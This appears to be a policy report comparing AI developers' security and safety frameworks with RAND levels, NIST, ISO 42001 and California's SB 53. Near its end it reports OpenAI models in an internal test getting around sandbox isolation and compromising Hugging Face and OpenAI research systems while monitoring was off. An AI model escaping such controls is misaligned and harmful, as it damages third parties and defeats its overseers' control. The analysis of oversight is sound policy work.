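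Anthropic disclosed the exclusion in the footnote, the changelog, the page of policy updates and the main text of the May 2025 document on ASL-3, but readers could still miss it. On the updates page, Anthropic calls the change a "minor revision". The policy's main text still lists "internal employees" among the attackers in scope, with the footnote attached. In the policy's summary, Anthropic promises strong protection against "non-state attackers", which most people would take to include a dishonest engineer.

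Anthropic still has some defences against such people despite the exclusion. Two-party control is designed to stop one employee from reaching the weights alone, and Google leaves further measures of that kind to its level 3. Anthropic's practice may therefore go beyond its stated scope, though it doesn't claim that the defences are good enough.

### ASL-3 is not RAND SL3

RAND SL3 is meant to stop insiders such as a senior researcher, who would almost certainly count as a sophisticated insider under Anthropic's definition.

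| Attacker | RAND SL3 | ASL-3, version 2.1 | ASL-3, version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised criminal hackers | In scope | In scope | In scope |
| Employee with no access to systems that process the weights | In scope | In scope | In scope |
| Employee who has such access or can request it | In scope | In scope, unless highly sophisticated and working for a state | Out of scope |
| State operation aimed at the company | Out of scope; SL4 or SL5 | Out of scope | Out of scope |

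The two goals were close until May 2025. Since then, ASL-3 has been the weaker goal on protection against insiders, regardless of what measures Anthropic has in place.

Anthropic does not equate ASL-3 with SL3 in any of these documents. The ASL numbers come from the biosafety analogy and predate RAND's final report by eight months. The two levels are easy to confuse, partly because the numbers match and partly because both scales aim level 3 mainly at criminals and level 4 at states. In version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that ASL-4 security would protect against theft by "state-level adversaries". Its goal for ASL-2, a system that "can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers", also has the same form as RAND's definitions. ASL-3 and SL3 are roughly alike in how they treat outsiders, but they differ on staff.

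### RAND SL4 as a recommendation to others

Anthropic never defined ASL-4. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and stopped using ASLs to set requirements for future models. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), has a table with three columns: a capability threshold, Anthropic's own plans for models that reach it, and "ambitious" recommendations for the whole industry. RAND SL4 appears twice, both times in the industry column.

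Anthropic first mentions RAND SL4 for models that could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, make novel chemical or biological weapons. A developer of such a model should be able to argue that even capable attackers are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by stealing or modifying it. This "would likely mean security roughly in line with RAND SL4", but Anthropic adds that the level needed depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible regime that enforces its recommendations. The second mention, for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate research, has almost the same wording but adds that companies or states inside such a regime need not treat one another as threats.

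The adjustment would roughly mean that, if the United States and China both joined a regime with credible enforcement, an American developer could leave Chinese intelligence services out of its threat model and defend against the remaining attackers. If the strongest of those were a criminal group, security nearer SL3 might be enough. RAND's levels don't change in this way, because its attacker classes don't depend on treaties.

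The adjustment can also raise the level. For automated research, Anthropic wants an argument that covers users and thieves "backed by top-tier states". RAND assigns the top-priority operations of the most capable states to SL5, so this goal seems to require more than the SL4 Anthropic names. In version 2.2, Anthropic expected that state-level protection might not be enough for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Version 3.0 gives roughly SL4 for both weapons and research, even though the attackers differ.

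Anthropic also stretches SL4 by applying it to modification of a model, not just theft. Many of RAND's defences against theft would also help against tampering with the weights, but RAND did not estimate how much.

Anthropic writes "roughly in line with RAND SL4" without saying whether it means SL4's goal, its measures or both, a question Google answers in a footnote. Anthropic's dislike of fixed lists suggests that it mainly means the goal.

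### What Anthropic plans for itself

In its own column, Anthropic plans much less. For novel weapons, it will apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. ASL-3 does not cover targeted state attacks or insiders with access, so this plan falls far short of the recommendation beside it. For automated research, Anthropic plans "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, and had launched these projects by April 2026. It also plans to keep comprehensive logs and use AI to search them for signs of trouble, including from insiders. Neither plan specifies a security level.

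Anthropic says explicitly that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the recommendations, but readers can lose track of this. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz approved of the new policy because security must now protect against insiders, with a recommendation that this extend to the CEO, and because it "names RAND SL4". This fairly summarizes what Anthropic wants from the industry, but a reader could easily conclude that Anthropic had promised to stop insiders or to reach SL4 itself.

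The recommendations do bind Anthropic in some circumstances. Under an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), if Anthropic were clearly ahead of all competitors with a model that could automate AI research, it would require a strong argument for safety "along the lines of" its recommendations, and would delay development until it had one or lost its lead. If all its competitors at that level had strong safety measures, Anthropic would match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, again delaying if necessary. Neither commitment applies if one competitor is close behind and careless. The second commitment is roughly the reverse of Google's comparison clause, under which Google may accept lower security because a competitor's is no better.

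One recommendation in version 3.0 is weaker than the rule it replaced. Under version 2.2, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons required ASL-3 security, meaning strong protection against most non-state attackers. Version 3.0 recommends that developers of such models take "precautions against opportunistic theft". That sounds more like ASL-2, although developers must also argue that theft won't make small groups much more dangerous. Anthropic plans to keep ASL-3 for its own models, so the change lowers only what it asks of other developers.

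### The same level with different triggers

Both mentions of SL4 have the same wording in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, but the thresholds that trigger them have changed considerably.

In version 3.0, a model reached the threshold for novel weapons if it could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced expert teams, with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Since Anthropic's May 2026 revision, the model must be able to stand in for scarce world-leading specialists, but the potential damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. The revised threshold requires a more capable model but covers a wider range of weapons.

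Anthropic's threshold for automated research was originally the ability to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. By version 3.4 of the policy, a model could reach it by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold would also be met if the rate of AI progress doubled, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic decided that a steady or slowing rate would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which had proved hard to define.

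These revisions are defensible, and Anthropic records them in its changelog. But they show that a commitment can change even when its reference to an outside standard stays the same. The security wording is the same in versions 3.0 and 3.4, so someone who compared only that wording would miss the changes to when a developer should reach SL4.

The policy has no threshold for offensive cyber capability. It applies SL4 only to models that reach its weapons or automated research thresholds, even though a model that is very good at hacking is an obvious target for theft by states. Google at least recommends its level 2+ for models that reach its cyber threshold.

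### Security in the Risk Reports

Since version 3.0, Anthropic's policy has required it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In the security appendix of the first report, from February 2026, Anthropic describes its security in terms of ASL-3's scope. It says it has "attempted to broadly align" with SOC 2 and two ISO standards, and lists ten controls without giving a RAND level. Many of these controls also appear in the May 2025 document, but some details are new. For instance, privileged accounts must log in again every hour, and the system rejects requests for sensitive resources from outside approved networks, even if the credentials are valid.

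Anthropic mentions RAND SL4 in the chapter on novel weapons, where it quotes its own industry recommendation. It then concludes that its models had not reached the threshold and does not assess its security against SL4. But SL4 means security against attackers with a state's resources, and Anthropic writes that it has not yet achieved security against capable state attackers. This suggests that, by its own account, it was below SL4 in February 2026.

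Anthropic published the next report on 14 August. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on its security content, identifies offensive cyber capability as the biggest cause of changes from the previous report, including changes to the appendix on weight security. This supports Anthropic's argument that threats move quickly. It also shows a drawback of having no cyber threshold, because the capability that most affected the company's security planning had no recommended security level.

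The August report also disclosed an embarrassing lapse. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters that should block help with biological weapons did not run on those chats from May 2025 to April 2026. This was a failure of safeguards against misuse, not of weight security, but it illustrates an advantage of listing specific controls. Anthropic could identify the lapse because a filter on a given set of chats is either on or off. It would be harder to establish that a general argument for safety had stopped being true eleven months earlier. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the lapse. Mowshowitz, who had at first been sceptical of these reports, wrote in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had revealed a lot that it did not have to.

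### Arguments instead of lists

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy defined ASLs partly by lists of required controls. In Appendix B of version 3.4, Anthropic says it has found such a list "overly rigid" for future levels of capability, and prefers to specify what a developer should argue and which attackers the argument should cover. It still uses "ASL-3" as a name for protections it already has, and promises to keep them at least as robust over time.

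There is a good case for avoiding rigid lists of controls. Nobody in 2023 could have written a sensible list for the models of 2026, and a company that has to satisfy an outdated list may spend money on the wrong defences. But Anthropic's list for ASL-3 is little evidence of this problem, because by 2025 it was hardly rigid. Most of it named broad categories, such as encryption and log management, introduced with "We expect this will include". The only number in the security standard's main criteria was the 5 to 10 per cent of staff.

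Anthropic also concedes the main disadvantage, which is that without specific requirements, one developer's view of good risk assessment and mitigation "may be very different from another's". The same worry led RAND to attach measures to its levels. Anthropic proposes that independent third parties, ideally with government backing, should judge each developer's argument. That could work at least as well as a list of requirements, because a competent judge can consider threats that no list anticipated. But few such judges exist yet, and for now Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's own argument is adequate.

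Anthropic's other reason is that if a careful company paused alone because it could not reach a level such as SL5, less careful companies would set the pace. Its post on version 3.0 cites RAND's view that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. The argument has some force, but Anthropic recommends SL4, and RAND's view of SL5 does not show that a single company could never reach SL4.

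In the same post, Anthropic writes that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 "in ways that made compliance easy to achieve", but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Instead, it kept a demanding level and dropped its promise to reach that level unilaterally. This is the more honest choice, because nobody who reads the table carefully will think that Anthropic has SL4 security. It is also a loss, because version 2.2 attached consequences to missing a level, while version 3.0 attaches none to missing SL4, except in the few cases in the appendix.

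If a company can adjust the level it uses, that level could lose its fixed meaning. This is a bigger problem with the word "roughly" than with the rule about attackers. No credible regime currently enforces Anthropic's recommendations, so under that rule a developer can't leave out any state, and the rule doesn't lower the security required today. It might do so later, and developers would then have an interest in calling a weak regime credible. But no rule defines "roughly". Two developers could both describe their security as roughly in line with SL4 while one had most of RAND's measures and the other had few.

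Anthropic may have to settle what it means by "roughly in line with RAND SL4." Its policy requires each Risk Report to discuss whether its models have crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether the company meets the matching recommendation. If a model can automate AI research and the public report has significant redactions, at least one outside reviewer must examine the full version and publish an assessment. The reviewer would need to know whether to compare Anthropic's security with RAND's goal for SL4 or with RAND's list of measures.

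## NIST and ISO in the frameworks of OpenAI and other developers

Google and Anthropic compare their security with RAND's levels. OpenAI relies more on NIST, ISO and SOC 2, which it cites in two documents. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is OpenAI's own policy on the most severe risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company meets new laws in California and the European Union. When OpenAI (2026) announced it, the company wrote that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach.

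### OpenAI's three phrases

In the governance framework, OpenAI uses three different phrases for its relation to outside standards. On page 2, it says its approach to frontier AI risks is "informed by" standards that include ISO 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). On page 14, it describes its information security and privacy programme as "aligned with ISO 27001, 27017, 27018, and 27701". On page 15, it says its security controls "are validated" by assessments that include SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification.

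The claims about audits and certification are the easiest to check, because an outside body vouches for each one. The claim on page 14 is harder to check, and the one on page 2 is nearly impossible to check.

OpenAI's claims about outside standards are strongest where its work most resembles that of any other software company. Outsiders have checked passwords, access logs and incident procedures for decades, and OpenAI can report that they have checked its own. Safety frameworks exist to address questions such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but OpenAI says only that its work on that question is "informed by" outside standards.

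OpenAI uses "aligned with" for standards of different kinds. ISO 27001 and the privacy standard ISO 27701 contain requirements, while ISO 27017 (cloud services) and ISO 27018 (personal data in public clouds) are mainly guidance on controls. "Aligned with" is about as much as OpenAI could claim for the guidance, but it could claim more for ISO 27001, since it reports certification on the next page.

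OpenAI does not give the edition of any of these standards or the scope of its certificate. The scope matters because an ISO 27001 certificate might cover the systems that serve paying customers but not the research clusters that hold unreleased models. OpenAI writes that its security programme protects model weights, and it lists encryption, multi-party approval and detailed logging for unreleased ones, but a reader can't tell whether the certifying auditor examined any of these protections.

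### Looking for NIST in the text

The governance framework does not connect any of OpenAI's practices to a specific NIST function or ISO clause, though readers can infer some connections. Its section on identifying risks resembles NIST's Map function, and its sections on analysing risks and sorting models into tiers resemble Measure. Its safeguards and incident response would go under Manage, and its allocation of responsibility under Govern. OpenAI also promises to reassess the framework at least once a year, much as ISO 42001 requires organisations to review their own systems.

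The resemblance between OpenAI's structure and NIST's four functions is poor evidence of influence, because almost any sensible plan would show it. Version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which appeared in April 2026, names no NIST, ISO, RAND or SOC document. Yet its process, divided into "anticipate; evaluate and mitigate; and decide", and its section on governance fit the four functions about as well as OpenAI's structure does.

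OpenAI's other sources are much easier to trace. Its definition of systemic risk includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, the same figures as in California's law. The *Preparedness Framework* used higher thresholds of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One of OpenAI's rules on updating model reports cites a numbered appendix of the EU Code of Practice, and its top tier for cyberattacks repeats the *Preparedness Framework*'s "Critical" threshold almost word for word.

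If a developer used a risk management standard, its framework could show it. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO's documents on risk, chiefly ISO 31000, its general guide, and ISO/IEC 23894, the counterpart for AI. It finds that developers often don't spell out basics such as what they mean by risk, why they chose a threshold, and how a test result translates into the severity and likelihood of harm. It recommends tying each threshold to severity and likelihood so that readers can compare thresholds across different risks.

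OpenAI's governance framework is newer than that comparison but has much the same gap. OpenAI writes that it estimates the severity and probability of harm for three of its four risk categories, but its published tiers describe only what a model can do. A model reaches Tier 2 for chemical and biological threats if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known one. OpenAI does not say how much more likely this makes an attack, or how many people might die. ISO 42001 asks organisations to assess consequences and, where applicable, likelihood, so even a rough published estimate would have been some evidence for the "informed by" claim.

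### The Preparedness Framework and its own "High standard"

In the security appendix to version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI writes that its practices "align with established frameworks" and gives four examples: ISO 27001, SOC 2, NIST SP 800-53 and FedRAMP. NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of more than a thousand security controls and enhancements for US government systems, with separate baselines for low, moderate and high impact. FedRAMP applies those controls to cloud services that federal agencies use, and providers must pass an assessment and obtain an authorisation. OpenAI does not say which baseline it means, and a provider can align with FedRAMP without holding an authorisation.

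By May 2026, OpenAI had replaced the two American government schemes in its list with three more ISO standards, without giving a reason. The change doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI dropped any controls, because the new document is partly for European regulators, who may know ISO better. But readers can't tell from the names alone whether it did.

The older document is more informative after it names the standards. It lists 16 practices that OpenAI "will require" for models with High capability, its term for a model that significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. Some are fairly concrete, such as multi-person approval for changes to critical infrastructure and on-call security staff around the clock. Others are vaguer, such as "consistent patching" of known vulnerabilities, for which RAND suggests deadlines in days. An auditor could still use this list even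 if OpenAI had cited no outside standard.

OpenAI calls the list its "High standard", and a model that reaches High capability must have security that meets it. The binding standard is therefore one OpenAI wrote itself. Other companies also call their own rules standards. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes how the company "re-engineered" its internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard. Using the word this way is fine, but readers can easily mistake "meets our standard" for a claim to meet an outside one.

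Version 2 sets no security standard for the next level, Critical. OpenAI promised instead to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company had started rewriting the framework because it had concluded that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability, and because an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during testing. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold, and it was still applying the existing framework. The four outside standards on OpenAI's list could not have settled what security such a model needs, because they don't grade security by what an AI model can do.

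### Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta

In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which has the same title as OpenAI's and was updated in February, Microsoft says it aimed for flexibility and set out processes that can incorporate best-practice techniques "as they mature". Microsoft is more definite about NIST in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, where it says it aligns its work with the AI RMF functions of Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The report groups a year's progress under those four headings, listing new methods of threat modelling for AI agents under Map, for example.

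Microsoft's mapping is simple and falls far short of covering all 72 NIST subcategories, but it lets readers question whether a given activity belongs under Map, or why Microsoft did little under another heading. OpenAI could add a similar mapping to its own framework with little work.

Microsoft and Anthropic go further on ISO 42001, the AI management standard, than OpenAI does in its framework. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes the company as "certified against ISO 42001" for products including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Foundry and GitHub Copilot. Anthropic (2026) writes on its transparency hub that it "achieved the ISO/IEC 42001:2023 standard for our AI management system".

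Meta promises security measures but names no standard to compare them with. For models at its highest risk threshold, it will tighten access to the weights to prevent theft and tampering "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". It also says it applies "risk management standards" across the company but does not identify them.

Meta names no risk standard, but it is specific about testing models. As an example of its criteria for release, it would want a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time on BioTIER, an outside test of requests that could support biological weapons, and at least 40 per cent of the time against each attack in a typical set. Readers may find 40 per cent low, but Meta says it may raise the figures where the risk is greater. By publishing these figures, Meta gives outsiders more to check on testing than OpenAI does by naming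 two risk standards.

| Document | Standard named | Wording | What the claim covers | Exceptions stated beside it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, governance framework, May 2026 | NIST AI RMF, ISO 42001 | "informed by" | Approach to frontier AI risks | None | None named |
| Same | ISO 27001, 27017, 27018, 27701 | "aligned with" | Security and privacy programme | None | SOC 2 evaluations in support |
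| Same | ISO 27001, SOC 2 Type II | "validated through" | Security controls | None | Certification body and accountant |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2, April 2025 | ISO 27001, SOC 2, NIST SP 800-53, FedRAMP | "align with" | Security practices | None | Third-party audits against "relevant standards" |
| Microsoft, transparency report | NIST AI RMF | "align" | AI development and release, under the four functions | None; adds a review before release | None named |
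| Microsoft, *Responsible AI in 2026* | ISO 42001 | "certified against" | Named products | None | Certification body |
| Anthropic, transparency hub, July 2026 | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | "achieved" | AI management system | None | Certification body |
| Meta, scaling framework, version 2, April 2026 | None | None | None | None | None |

Of the seven claims in the table, three report an audit or certificate, three use some form of "align", and one uses "informed by". Only Microsoft's claim about NIST specifies a part of the standard, and only Anthropic gives an edition. No company states an exception next to its claim. Google's footnote on RAND looks better, and even the phrase "attempted to broadly align" in Anthropic's first Risk Report hints at gaps.

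### The seven smaller frameworks

The remaining developers with published frameworks are Amazon, xAI (now part of SpaceX), the chipmaker NVIDIA, the Canadian developer Cohere, the Emirati technology group G42, the South Korean internet company Naver, and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. METR compared their frameworks with those of the larger companies on nine elements, from capability thresholds to plans for updates. None of the nine covers whether a developer follows an outside standard, which suggests that specialists give such citations little weight when they compare frameworks.

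The excerpts that METR collected show that most of the developers worry about models that help people make biological weapons, but each defines its threshold in its own words. G42's threshold concerns a person "with only introductory biology experience". OpenAI refers to novices with a basic technical background in a relevant field and measures the model's help against the tools available in 2021. Magic writes of a non-expert who can synthesise "a viable pandemic agent" with the model's help. Neither NIST's framework nor ISO 42001 contains a threshold, so a developer that followed both would still have to decide for itself how much help is too much.

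The frameworks of Cohere, NVIDIA and Naver have no capability thresholds, by METR's count. Cohere concentrates on harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs, and NVIDIA grades risk by a model's capabilities, intended use and autonomy. Both approaches are closer to ordinary product risk management, so general standards probably fit these two companies better than one trying to prevent a pandemic. Naver's framework is the only one of the twelve without measures to secure model weights.

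Surveys like this go out of date quickly. METR (2025) listed xAI's document as a draft in March 2025, but the "draft" label was gone by December. Within eight months of the December edition, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft had replaced the versions METR examined, and OpenAI had added a second framework. A developer may well cite a different standard, or none, in its next version.

### What an ISO 42001 certificate covers

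To certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor reviews its documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company does what it has written down. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. Ziosi and colleagues left ISO 42001 out of their detailed comparison because risk management is only part of what it covers.

For example, a hospital that wants to buy Microsoft 365 Copilot can see that the product is in Microsoft's published scope and infer that an auditor has examined the system Microsoft uses to manage it. The hospital learns nothing about Microsoft products outside the scope. It also doesn't learn how often Copilot gives wrong answers, because the standard sets no maximum error rate.

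The same limit applies to dangerous capabilities, because the standard requires an orderly decision process but leaves the decision to the organisation. Suppose a developer finds that its new model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. It records the risk, trains the model to refuse such requests, judges the remaining risk acceptable and releases the model. If the developer followed its own procedure and the standard's requirements, an auditor could find full conformity even if the refusals turn out to be easy to get around. A second developer might secure the same model and not release it, which would be safer for the public, but fail its audit because it kept poor records of why.

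A company that assesses every model, makes someone responsible for the result and follows up its failures will probably make fewer bad releases than one that improvises. But readers may mistake an ISO 42001 certificate for evidence about a particular model, and Anthropic's presentation makes this a little too easy. It lists its certificate among techniques for assessing catastrophic and other risks, alongside red-teaming and tests before deployment, and says that such certifications "provide independent validation of our risk frameworks". A reader could reasonably conclude that an auditor had judged Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy adequate for preventing catastrophes, which an ISO 42001 audit would not establish.

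An incident at OpenAI illustrates the difference for information security. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI reported ISO 27001 certification and said it runs models in sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default. Later that year, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described how models in an internal cybersecurity test had got around the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. According to Constantin, OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

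None of this shows that the certificate was undeserved. The research systems may have been outside its scope, and certified companies often have incidents. A management system is supposed to ensure that the company finds the cause and corrects it, and OpenAI did introduce new monitoring as a correction. The monitoring checks every token (the small units in which a model reads and writes text), aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds about 20 per cent to computing costs. OpenAI now requires it for reinforcement learning on all its more capable models.

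An auditor with access to the logs could also disprove these figures by finding a run without monitoring or an alert that took two hours, which isn't possible with a phrase like "informed by".

### Whether "informed by" is good enough

OpenAI's phrase "informed by" can reasonably be defended. NIST wrote its framework for organisations of every size and sector and expected users to adapt it. Since the framework has no conformity test, the phrase is a modest claim and may be exactly true.

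Following the standards more closely might not help. Ziosi and colleagues describe them as often abstract, not designed with frontier AI in mind, and slow to change (ISO reviews its standards every five years). They also found useful practices in developers' frameworks that general risk standards omit or rarely mention, such as channels for reporting serious incidents and stress tests by third parties. A developer that kept strictly to ISO's documents could end up with a tidier framework that dealt less well with its actual risks.

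The defence works better for NIST than for ISO 42001, though OpenAI puts both in the same sentence. The phrase OpenAI uses for both is close to the strongest claim anyone can make about the NIST document, but ISO 42001 has requirements and a conformity test, which two of OpenAI's competitors report that they have passed. Using the same phrase for both hides how much more a developer can claim about ISO 42001.

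The sentence on page 2 is of little use to the reader because it would be true even if OpenAI had read NIST's framework, borrowed one idea and ignored the rest. An employee who thought the company managed its risks badly could not use the sentence to show it. Its main effect is to put two respected names, NIST and ISO, near the start of the document, and this effect is small because OpenAI makes no further use of them. The sentence may be there mostly because California's law asks large developers to describe how they incorporate such standards.

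NIST suggests that organisations write a "profile", which lets them adapt its framework without losing the detail. A profile records how an organisation applies the functions and subcategories in its own setting, and can describe both current practice and a target. NIST published its own profile for generative AI in 2024. OpenAI could mark which of that document's suggested actions it takes, which it has replaced and which it considers irrelevant. Secrecy would be a weaker objection to publishing this than to publishing model weights, because most of the subcategories concern responsibilities, documentation and testing. The published profile would show which parts of the framework OpenAI had adopted, so critics could object to specific omissions.

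### New standards from the developers

OpenAI argues that its own incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, show that the whole industry needs stronger safety and cybersecurity standards. It also wants governments to require developers to secure the systems they control.

OpenAI has also helped to found the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that Appia will turn international standards and established frameworks into "practical assessment criteria" so that third parties can check whether an organisation conforms. OpenAI calls this "a critical missing trust layer". That comes close to conceding the objection to "informed by", because if outsiders need new criteria before they can check conformity, a company that only cites the existing documents has given them little to check.

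Microsoft also works with Appia, according to SecurityBrief Asia, a trade news site. Anthropic contributes to the playbook that accompanies NIST's framework and helps the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, develop controls for AI. OpenAI takes part in the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, which is responsible for ISO 42001, so it helps shape a standard that it cites.

It is normal for companies to help write the standards for their own industry, and they often know the most about it. But the criteria could end up matching what Appia's founders already do. A criterion that one of the founders fails would be a useful early sign that this isn't happening.

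Appia will also be limited by its source material. If it translates ISO 42001 faithfully, it will produce better ways to check that a company has a process for assessing its models. But the standard does not set a level of biological or cyber capability at which a model needs stronger protection. Someone would have to write that part from scratch and persuade competing developers to accept the same number. OpenAI's shared playbook for outside evaluations is a modest step in that direction. It sets out what testers should disclose, including which system they tested, what tools it could use and how they tried to draw out its abilities. Two developers who followed it could at least compare their test results, even if they disagreed about which result should stop a release.

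## California's SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice: what the law makes of a cited standard

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework that addresses outside standards. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a separate document to meet this requirement and kept their own safety policies alongside it. In the European Union, a draft of the Code of Practice for AI developers included RAND SL3, but the reference was later removed.

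### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies in full to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must describe in its framework how it "approaches" ten matters, including capability thresholds and the security of unreleased model weights. The first is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

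SB 53 does not name any of these standards or require developers to conform to one. It does require them to address standards, but a company could probably satisfy the clause by writing that it had reviewed the published standards, found most of them too general for frontier models, and used a few ideas from two of them.

Some summaries make SB 53 stricter than it is. The law does not require developers to publicly report how they fall short of global standards and best practices, although the law firm Steptoe tells its readers that it does. Such a duty would be useful, because developers rarely list their exceptions when they cite NIST or ISO. The statute also does not name NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or ISO 42001, which other summaries give as examples of the standards meant. These are sensible guesses, and OpenAI cites both, but California could have named them in the statute,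 as Colorado did in its 2024 AI law.

SB 53 gives outside documents legal force in its rules on reporting incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's own. A developer can then declare that it will follow that document instead. Meeting its standards counts as compliance with California's reporting rules, and failing to meet them is a violation. This means that a guidance document, which normally isn't binding, can become binding on a developer. SB 53 has no similar provision for the standards a developer cites in its safety framework.

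SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so those standards can become binding only through the developer's own wording. Suppose a company writes that it follows every measure in RAND's SL3 benchmark, which allows at most 20 people to copy the weights. If 21 people can copy them, the company has broken its framework and the state can seek a penalty. If the company had written "generally aligned with RAND SL3", it probably wouldn't be in breach, so its lawyers may well advise using the vaguer phrase.

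SB 53 discourages some kinds of drift. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it would have to explain publicly why it replaced "SL3" with "SL2". But the duty applies only when the framework itself changes, so a company that gradually lowers its idea of what "aligned" requires, without editing the document, doesn't have to explain the shift.

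SB 53 also weakens the argument that developers have to be vague to protect secrets. A developer may redact details to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets, but it must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and it must keep the full text for five years. It could therefore publish a list of the RAND measures it follows and black out the sensitive entries.

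California has not yet settled how much detail it will expect. *Trust but Verify* (Scott Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists this among the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years. It describes the law as relying on companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the means to verify the companies' claims. A claim such as "informed by ISO 42001" gives those bodies very little to verify.

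### The ban on misleading statements

SB 53 bars every frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk its models pose or how it manages that risk. It also bars large developers from making such a statement about whether they have implemented their frameworks or comply with them. Both bans exempt statements that the developer made in good faith and had reasonable grounds for at the time, so an honest but careless claim could still be a violation.

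The penalty under SB 53 depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for it. A competitor that loses business to a company with an inflated security claim can't sue under the law, and neither can a customer who relied on the claim.

Earlier versions of the bill were tougher. According to a California Assembly analysis, the July 2025 version would have required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers complied with their own safety protocols. The final law requires no audits, only a description of how the developer approaches using third parties. According to another Assembly analysis, the September amendments added the good-faith exception and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Multiple violations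 could raise the total, but the act does not explain how to count them.

The audits would have mattered more than the larger penalty, because a company that wrote "aligned with ISO 27001" would have had to explain what it meant before an auditor could decide whether it complied.

### Whether "aligned with" could break the law

A statement can mislead even if every word in it is defensible, so describing a programme as "aligned with" a standard could in principle be a violation. For example, a developer might write that the programme protecting its model weights is aligned with ISO 27001, even though an internal review has found that the company never completed a risk assessment or audited the programme, both of which the standard requires. Because "aligned with" has no agreed definition, the developer could reply that it meant only the standard's general aims.

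The attorney general would have to argue that readers took the phrase to mean more than this, and that the difference mattered to how they judged the company's management of catastrophic risk. The internal review would make it hard for the developer to claim good faith, and without such a document the case would be much weaker. The developer would face even less legal risk if it had written "informed by" instead.

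Whoever wrote the internal review would be an important witness. SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't stop them from reporting violations to the attorney general or punish them for doing so. These employees may know which parts of a cited standard the company ignores, but a violation is harder to report if the company's promise to follow the standard was vague.

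The ban gives developers one good reason to be open about what they leave out. Because Google's footnote excludes RAND's measures, it would be difficult to argue that Google misled anyone who read it. A company that cites "RAND SL3" without mentioning the measures has less protection. But the most useful claims also carry the greatest legal risk. "Certified to ISO 27001", for example, is false if the certificate has lapsed, and anyone can find that out. The liability is still modest compared with what defence contractors face for false claims about NIST's cybersecurity rules.

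An early dispute over SB 53 showed how much ambiguity can help a developer. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The group said the model had reached that risk level and that OpenAI had apparently released it without the safeguards.

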